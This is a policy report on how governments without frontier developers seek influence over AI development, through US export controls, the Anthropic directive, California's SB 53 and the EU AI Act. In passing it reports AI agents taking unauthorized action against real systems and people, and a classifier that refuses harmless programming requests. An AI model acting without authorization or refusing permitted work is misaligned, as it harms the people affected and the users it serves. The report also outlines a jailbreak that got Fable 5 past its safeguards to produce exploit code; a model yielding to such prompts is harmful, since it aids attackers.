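# How jurisdictions keep influence over frontier AI development they cannot control

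## What is the difference between controlling AI development and influencing it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, currently models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Nearly all the companies that train them, called frontier developers, have their headquarters and main operations in the United States or China, the technology's two host states. People almost everywhere else also use the models or are affected by how others use them, but their governments cannot decide what goes into a model, how long its developer tests it or when it goes on sale.

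Jurisdictions that cannot control frontier AI development can still try to influence it. Control is the ability to order or forbid a step in development and have the order obeyed. Influence is the ability to change what developers or host states choose to do without commanding them. Leverage is influence that rests on something the other side needs and could lose, such as customers, chips or electricity. If foreign scientists show a company a flaw in its model and the company fixes it, the scientists have influence, but they have leverage only if losing their help would hurt the company.

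Some scholars use "leverage" more loosely. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a study of states that sit between the United States and China, traces influence to a state's position in flows of information, resources and authority, and counts flexibility and skill at brokerage as sources of leverage. Good diplomacy surely helps, but the narrower sense, in which a state has leverage only if it has something the other side would miss, has the advantage that one can check it against facts.

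### One release seen from three capitals

The US government can restrict the release of an American company's finished model by order. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls (laws that require a licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons) to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, and that the company disabled them for everyone. This was control over access to finished models rather than over their training.

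Brussels also has legal powers, but over a market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of the most advanced models. It can request information and access to a model, require measures against risk, fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Talks usually come first. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make commitments offered during a structured dialogue legally binding and close the matter. These powers amount to control over whether the model stays on sale in Europe, but the Commission has only influence over its release elsewhere. How much influence it has depends on whether the company prefers one model for all countries to a separate European version. This is the question behind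 the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules abroad.

Britain has so far influenced frontier AI companies by being useful to them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and access to leading models before their release. No law obliges a company to grant that access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and points out that the arrangement depends on the companies' goodwill. In Parliament, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists statutory access to models and a "power to stop" among the things Britain lacks. The government has begun to seek legal powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes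 a clause tabled in October that would let ministers inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Passing such a clause would give Britain a legal claim over a Californian firm, but it would give Britain control only if the firm obeyed.

### How a frontier model comes about

Release is the last step of a long process, and most of the earlier steps happen in factories and data centres. Specialised firms design AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the leading ones, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Other firms supply fast memory and package the parts together. Operators then install the chips in data centres, often by the hundred thousand, and connect them to very large supplies of electricity. Chips and data-centre capacity are together called compute.

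Paying for compute is a separate step. In June, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimated 2026 spending by the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or about 2% of US GDP, and worldwide data centre spending at almost $1 trillion.

Once the machines are in place, researchers design the model, gather data and run experiments. A training run then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Runs for leading models have lasted more than 100 days. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and the company decides whether to release it and in what form. It can keep the parameters private and sell access over the internet, or publish them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Publishing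 them reduces the company's control, because it can quickly cut off customers who use its online service but cannot recall parameters that people have already downloaded.

The same kind of data centre can serve research, training or inference (running a finished model for its users). A country may therefore host a huge data centre without hosting any of the work that shapes a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates the three uses separately for five leading developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

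Different kinds of jurisdiction have a hand at different steps:

| Kind of jurisdiction | Where it has a hand | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Any step on its territory, as far as its laws reach | United States, China |
| State or province inside a host state | Training, testing and release by resident companies | California |
| Supplier of parts | Chips and the machines that make them | Taiwan, the Netherlands |
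| Large market | Release, and through it testing | European Union |
| Investor | Capital and data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| Employer of experts | Research and testing | United Kingdom |

Many jurisdictions fit more than one row. Britain is also a sizeable market, and the United States both hosts developers and supplies chip designs.

Taking part in one step of AI development gives a jurisdiction more influence when few others can perform that step. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150, roughly the same as a market of nine equal firms, and cloud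 computing scores 1,410. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100, and leading-edge lithography, the printing of circuits, 10,000. Steps with scores near 10,000 are chokepoints, meaning that few suppliers can perform them and buyers cannot soon replace those suppliers.

The low score for models can be misleading, however, because it counts firms, and a market with many competing firms can still fall almost entirely under two governments.

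### How much of it is in the United States and China?

The United States and China are often said to hold 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, take this figure from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, whose *The Rise of Sovereign AI* takes it from Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15% (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip). The many citations therefore go back to one dataset, now a year and a half old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) says that the dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance, but describes the distribution between countries as broadly representative. It also warns that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since customers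 can rent many of these systems from abroad.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs and production records. It reported in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. This leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, compared with about a tenth in the older figures. The difference shouldn't be read as a trend, because one estimate counts known clusters and the other traces chips through trade. China's share is also uncertain because smuggled chips made up about a third of Chinese compute at the end of 2025, by the same group's median estimate. Ownership is clearer, with five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

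Developers are at least as concentrated. Stanford HAI, again using Epoch AI's data, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, with one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a much broader category than "frontier". To identify frontier developers, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Based on published estimates up to 30 July 2026, it found no developer above that threshold with headquarters outside the United States and China. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both fell below it. The threshold is only a rough marker of capability, and outsiders have to estimate how much computing a model used because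 leading developers seldom publish that figure.

### What a middle power is

Governments without a frontier developer differ greatly in what they can do. Writers on AI policy call the better-placed ones middle powers, but they disagree about which countries qualify. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) limits the term to advanced economies with some niche or source of leverage, roughly the G20 without the United States and China. Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses it for countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence AI's development, use and governance. Schwab and colleagues do not require an advanced economy and look instead for a market, regional influence or regulatory activity, so they include Kenya and Nigeria.

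In this report, a middle power is a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has enough market, industry or expertise to influence frontier AI development. The European Union and Taiwan both qualify. So does the United Kingdom, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its owner is American. California does not qualify, because it is part of a host state, the United States, and has frontier developers on its own territory.

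### A test for leverage

A government can hold enough of something to matter to AI development and still lack leverage, and governments tend to overrate what they hold. The following sections therefore apply the same four questions to each case. These questions are this report's own test, based on the literature on economic coercion, which Akimitsu summarises. Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can turn a partner's lopsided dependence on trade into political power, and David Baldwin set out in 1985 how to evaluate economic tools of statecraft. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman showed in 2019 how states with authority over the central nodes of a network can shut adversaries out. Clayton and colleagues (2026) model how a dominant state combines threats across several relationships to win concessions.

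1. **Does the other side need the thing?** Both sides gain from most trade. Power goes to the side that would miss it less.
2. **Can it find a substitute?** The substitute need not be as good. It only has to be good enough to make giving in the worse option.
3. **How soon does withholding it hurt?** A threat works best if the damage arrives before the target can use up its stocks and build an alternative.
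4. **Can the jurisdiction that withholds it bear the retaliation?** The target may hold levers of its own, in trade, defence or finance as well as in AI.

Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, shows how the answers can conflict. Chinese producers supply almost all of the world's gallium, so buyers have few alternatives today. A higher price alone would do little harm: if an input makes up 1% of a product's cost and its price triples, the product's cost rises by only 2%. The danger, as Akimitsu argues, is losing the input altogether. But gallium is a by-product of common aluminium ores, and other countries could refine it if they built the plants, so the threat weakens over time. Retaliation would also be serious for China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply.

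### What governments want influence for

Governments want several things from developers, one of which is safer models. A model's dangerous abilities arise in training and pass to every system built on it, so a choice made on one continent can harm a country on another. Recent tests have made this concern more concrete. Schwab and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people.

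Another aim is assured access. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the use of frontier models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days, regardless of alliances, and they worry most about countries that come to need such models for cyber defence. Governments also want a share of the economic benefits. Schwab and colleagues, who write about risk, concede that for many governments a fair share of the benefits is the more pressing concern. The last aim is to protect local law. In their example, a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children, but the crime may take place wherever someone uses it.

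One means of influence will not always serve all four aims. A government that fears losing access has a reason to soften its safety demands, and one that depends on data-centre investment may hesitate to fine the investor. People disagree about which aim should come first.

### Why influence became a goal in itself

A government that could command AI developers would make rules for them and have little reason to talk about influence. Most governments have found their ability to do this limited. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found only 22% of the relevant provisions in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires a model's developer to have it evaluated.

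Many jurisdictions also cannot end their dependence on foreign AI by building their own. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects, which are government-backed efforts to secure a domestic supply of compute, models or data. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. A country that fills a national data centre with American chips depends on the chip supplier instead of the cloud provider. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China, though it thinks middle powers can gain some control and leverage.

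According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers' domestic rules were never likely to constrain frontier development much, and that trying to do so is now counterproductive. He thinks these countries should concentrate on how people and firms use the models. But some choices, such as what a model can do, are made before anyone uses it.

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (January 2025) says that Britain should be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", and tells a new state unit to seek both economic upside from frontier AI and influence over its governance. The plan says that nobody can be certain what AI will look like in ten years, but that if progress continues, a stake in the technology could decide whether Britain helps to shape it or sees the decisions "made entirely outside our borders". A government that does not know whether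 it will one day need a safety fix, a guaranteed supply or a share of the profits has reason to build influence before it finds out.

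## How much power does a government have over developers based on its territory?

A host state can use ordinary law against a frontier developer's managers, staff, bank accounts and computers. Until June 2026, nobody knew how far the US government would use this power to control a finished AI model. That month, it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two models the company had already released. Anthropic obeyed the same day, although lawyers doubted the order's legal basis. The company and the government spent the next 18 days negotiating an end to the order.

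### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its cyber defence programme. Fable 5 went on general sale with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

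The government learned of this and sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country also counts as an export, so the order applied to, for example, a French engineer in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience.

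Export rules normally work through published lists of goods and destinations. Lutnick used a quicker method, an "is-informed" letter, in which officials privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had been as broad as this one.

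*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two grounds the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

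Both grounds could be challenged. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its parameters or source code, as controlled technology, or treated the use of software over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said remote access is not an export, and a bill in Congress that would create the power the letter relied on. The rule on military intelligence applies to named countries, but the order covered Canadians and Russians alike. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent to Lutnick on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the public notice process in the 2018 Act and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. An Anthropic customer with employees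 in Canada sued to overturn the directive, and the case was still pending when the government withdrew the controls.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its own foreign employees also lost access. Older Claude models stayed on sale. The order was formally an export measure, but it had the effect of a product recall in the American market, which export law doesn't normally provide for.

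Anthropic complied under protest. It argued that the jailbreak was narrow, and it later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but if it is right, the order removed one company's products from the market without removing the ability that worried the government. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

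### What Anthropic agreed to

The company's technical staff met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The State of AI, citing Reuters, reported that there were more than 100 such organisations. Fable 5 remained subject to controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

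The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the letter ending the controls listed three commitments: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

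Anthropic's own list of commitments is more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised:

- early access for government evaluators to each model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside them
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- dedicated research teams and a significant allocation of compute for government testing
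- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but as a result Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The directive controlled access to finished models but not their training. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) observes that restrictions around the time of release do not slow development at the frontier. Anthropic could keep training models, though its foreign researchers lost access to its best ones for two weeks. Washington's lasting gain was a set of promises about future models. It obtained these promises by bargaining, and most of them build on testing work that Anthropic says it had already been doing with the government for nearly two years.

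The directive also seemed inconsistent with the White House's own policy. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that rules out mandatory federal licensing and sets up a voluntary scheme, under which developers offer advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ten days later, a member of his cabinet imposed a licence requirement by letter.

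### Did the government also bar GPT-5.6?

The US government appears to have requested, rather than ordered, the limited preview that preceded the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in early July. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that it was beginning with a limited preview "at their request", and that such a process should not become the long-term default. A White House official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) suggests that the government had forbidden an earlier launch, since it describes restrictions that the administration had "lifted" and a "green light" for release, but no source describes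 a licence requirement or a legal order.

OpenAI waited about two weeks while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the models, then released them on 9 July. It may well have been free to refuse, but the request came 13 days after the letter to Anthropic, while Fable 5 was still off the market. An order against one firm can make its competitors more likely to agree to requests, because they have seen what the government can do to a developer that displeases it.

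### How allies lost access

European Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May, and the company offered access to Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The directive ended that offer within days. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to handle the model, and that an ENISA official confirmed the agency had no active access, though some accounts imply that it was already using the model.

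Regaining access took all summer. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes a meeting that ENISA and Anthropic held while the directive was in force, with both sides looking for an arrangement that Washington would accept. After 30 June, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations. ENISA began testing it in September, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, but by then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA did not get. An insider said that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get 5.1 either, although it had been among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos.

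Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said it proved the need for European AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before the G7 summit as a warning about relying on American technology. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, was more sceptical. It argued that the dependence is real but extends well beyond Europe, and that foreigners lost two models while the rest of Anthropic's service kept running. That reading seems right about the motive, since the order did not single out Europeans. But a foreign agency that needs the best model for cyber defence can still lose it suddenly.

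Washington also faced pressure from within the United States. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift the restrictions. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* counts more than 100 American and allied signatories within a week, and reports that leading figures said the decision harmed US interests and pushed allies away. It also notes reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and Lutnick cannot withdraw those models with a letter.

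### The Pentagon as a customer

Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also pressured Anthropic, but by threatening its sales rather than by giving it an order. It said it would stop buying from the company and bar its own contractors from using Anthropic's products in their military work.

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that allowed national security work but barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ensuing dispute, drawing on a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept such a term, but it refused. On 3 March Hegseth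 formally declared that Claude presented a significant "supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Chatham House notes that no American company had received this label before.

The Pentagon relied on two statutes to designate Anthropic, so there are two lawsuits, with opposite results so far. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the designation under one of them. The judge found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The record did not suggest that officials really feared sabotage, since they were still pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the designation. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

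On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a court of appeals in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted in the majority opinion that the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the military thought necessary (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue removing Claude and barring contractors from using it on defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take it up, because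 since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

The designation has been weak leverage on the first of the four questions set out earlier, whether the other side needs what is being withheld. Losing a $200 million contract matters little to a company that investors valued at more than $900 billion by June. The limits on contractors threatened more of Anthropic's business, yet it kept its two restrictions and chose to litigate. The government also needed Anthropic's help. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries, even while the Pentagon fights the company in court.

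The Anthropic case shows only how this pressure works on a rich company willing to fight. It may work better on a developer that depends more on government sales. On 5 June a national security directive ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Firms that want this business now know the terms in advance, and those that quietly accept them won't appear in court records.

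### Could a developer move abroad?

A company that has had two such disputes with its own government in four months might consider leaving. Whether it could leave also matters to other governments, because a credible threat to move would weaken the host government's influence over it and let other countries compete to attract it.

Redwood Research, an American organisation that works on AI safety, argues that the American government could use export controls and emergency economic powers to stop an AI company from moving abroad. The argument about export controls has become more plausible since June. To work abroad, the company would need its models' parameters, its training code and the unpublished know-how of its staff, and sending controlled technology out of the country is an export in the most traditional sense. Lawyers were troubled by the June letter because of the objection that remote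 use is not an export, but that objection would not help a company that was shipping the model itself. The government would not need to publish a rule either, because an is-informed letter takes effect at once.

A US president could use emergency powers to stop an American developer from moving its money abroad or restructuring under a foreign parent company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Moving the developer's assets to a new parent company in Paris or Toronto would be such a transaction.

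Courts could weaken this argument. The 1977 Act requires an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from outside the country, and a judge might doubt that a company's move to an allied democracy qualifies. The Supreme Court has already read the Act narrowly, ruling in February 2026 that it does not authorise tariffs. American researchers can also resign and take jobs in London, and export law covers any controlled technology they bring with them but not their general skill. Departures spread over years, or the gradual growth of a developer's offices in allied countries, would be much harder to block than a single announced move. Both powers are also discretionary, so a president who could keep a company in the country might choose not to.

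Anton Leicht, the policy writer whose doubts about domestic rules came up earlier, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the law. Leicht argues that Europe lacks the compute and capital markets that a frontier developer needs. In early 2026 Anthropic had the use of about a million Trainium2 chips, roughly 17 times the 57,000 or so AI accelerators in all of the EU's public supercomputers combined. Chips differ in speed, so the ratio is a rough guide, but no plausible adjustment closes the gap. Amazon designs and owns the Trainium2 chips, so Anthropic could not take them along if it moved.

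A developer that expects to need tens of billions of dollars more from investors also has a strong reason to stay close to them. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press, in the largest initial public offering on record.

The comparison with public supercomputers somewhat understates Europe's capacity because it leaves out private data centres, though American companies own many of those. A developer with its headquarters in Europe could keep renting chips in Virginia or Indiana, but it would then remain exposed to the US government, which it had tried to escape. Leicht's argument would be weaker if a foreign government or investor built and owned comparable capacity, or if developers learned to train leading models with far fewer chips. Building that capacity would take years, during which the company's competitors would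 keep training.

The two arguments support each other because they fail under different conditions. If a president friendly to the developer or a court hostile to the restrictions removed the legal barrier, the shortage of chips would remain. A huge new data centre in Norway or Abu Dhabi would ease that shortage without changing the law. For now a sudden departure looks close to impossible, and other governments would be unwise to plan around attracting a whole frontier developer.

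### California and its two bills

Leaving California is much easier than leaving the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state, but California has no export controls to keep them there, and a company that moves to Texas keeps its investors and chips and stays under the same federal regulators. California has still tried twice to regulate frontier developers.

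The earlier attempt, Senate Bill 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the threat made no sense, because the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

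Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, largely on those ideas. Anthropic endorsed it, Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties for firms with over $500 million in annual revenue |
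| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the firm publishes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
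| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer tests for catastrophic risk, protects the model's parameters from theft, and decides whether to proceed. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally. This requirement is unusual because most AI rules begin when a product reaches customers. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it breaks the law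 if it departs from its published framework or makes a materially false statement about the risk.

Nobody outside the governor's office can say how much the threat to leave contributed to the veto of SB 1047. The timing suggests that it mattered, and Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and several California Democrats in Congress had also opposed it. The law that later passed omits the release ban, the shutdown requirement and the yearly audit, all of which the industry had resisted.

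### Can firms escape by leaving the state?

As Wiener pointed out in reply to OpenAI, a state that regulates everyone who sells to its residents keeps its authority over a company that moves away, so the threat was weaker than it sounded. California has about 39 million people and a larger economy than all but a few countries, so losing its customers would cost a developer far more than complying with SB 53. The Supreme Court has tolerated this kind of reach. In 2023 it upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states.

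A company's threat to leave a jurisdiction can be credible, but the company may still need workers who live there. Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin, Texas, in 2021, and announced the relocation of SpaceX and the social network X in 2024. But in 2023 Tesla opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto because the engineers it wanted were there. Frontier developers depend even more on a small number of specialists, many of whom live around San Francisco and could join a competitor rather than move.

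Other states may also make one state's rules harder to avoid by passing similar ones. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. A developer would have to give up customers in both states to avoid such duties altogether.

California therefore keeps much of its power over developers that move their headquarters elsewhere, at least for duties that attach to selling a model. Its power is weaker over models that a company only uses internally, because the state has no sale to regulate, and a developer with no offices or staff in California would have a better case for ignoring its rules. SB 53's modest demands also help, because a bill as costly as SB 1047 would have given companies more reason to test how far the state's authority extends.

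### Pre-emption from Washington

Companies that dislike a state's rules can also ask Congress to override them. A valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, so pre-emption would free developers from SB 53 without their having to relocate.

Congress's first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, which offered the states nothing in return. The House of Representatives passed it in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so California's SB 53 still took effect three weeks later.

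Later proposals combined pre-emption with federal duties. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). SB 53 fits that description closely. By September Senate negotiators were discussing stronger federal requirements in exchange for pre-emption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports a draft that would have overridden state AI laws, placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

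None of this had become law by December 2026. On 4 December, the AI policy publication Transformer counted three major proposals on frontier AI in Congress, including a revised bill from Trahan (*The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

In eighteen months, federal policymakers went from demanding that states stop regulating AI, to offering national safety rules in exchange, to proposing bills that leave stricter state laws in place. California probably contributed to this shift, because companies that want one national rule have more reason to accept federal duties when the alternative is a growing set of state ones. Alarm about the models surely also mattered, and after the events of June it may have mattered more.

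## Can a large market change models built elsewhere?

California keeps its authority over an AI company that moves to Texas if the company still sells to Californians. The European Union likewise regulates companies that have never had a headquarters in Europe. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model (the Act's term for a model that can perform a wide range of tasks) in the EU market of roughly 450 million people. The Act changes what an American or a Brazilian can buy only if the developer chooses to follow European rules outside Europe too.

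### How the Brussels effect works

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of European rules the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article. It doesn't require a treaty or any foreign government's consent. A company follows EU rules to sell in Europe. If making a second version for the rest of the world would cost more than it saved, the company sells the European version everywhere, which is the de facto effect. Other legislatures may also copy the rules, which is the de jure effect. Companies that already comply sometimes encourage this, because a domestic law puts the same burden on their local competitors.

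Bradford's account has five conditions:

1. The market is so large that leaving it would hurt a company more than complying.
2. The regulator has the expertise, staff and legal powers to enforce its rules.
3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise companies have nothing to change.
4. The target cannot escape by moving. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so rules on consumer products work better than rules on capital, which investors can take abroad.
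5. The company cannot cheaply divide its product or its conduct by market, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

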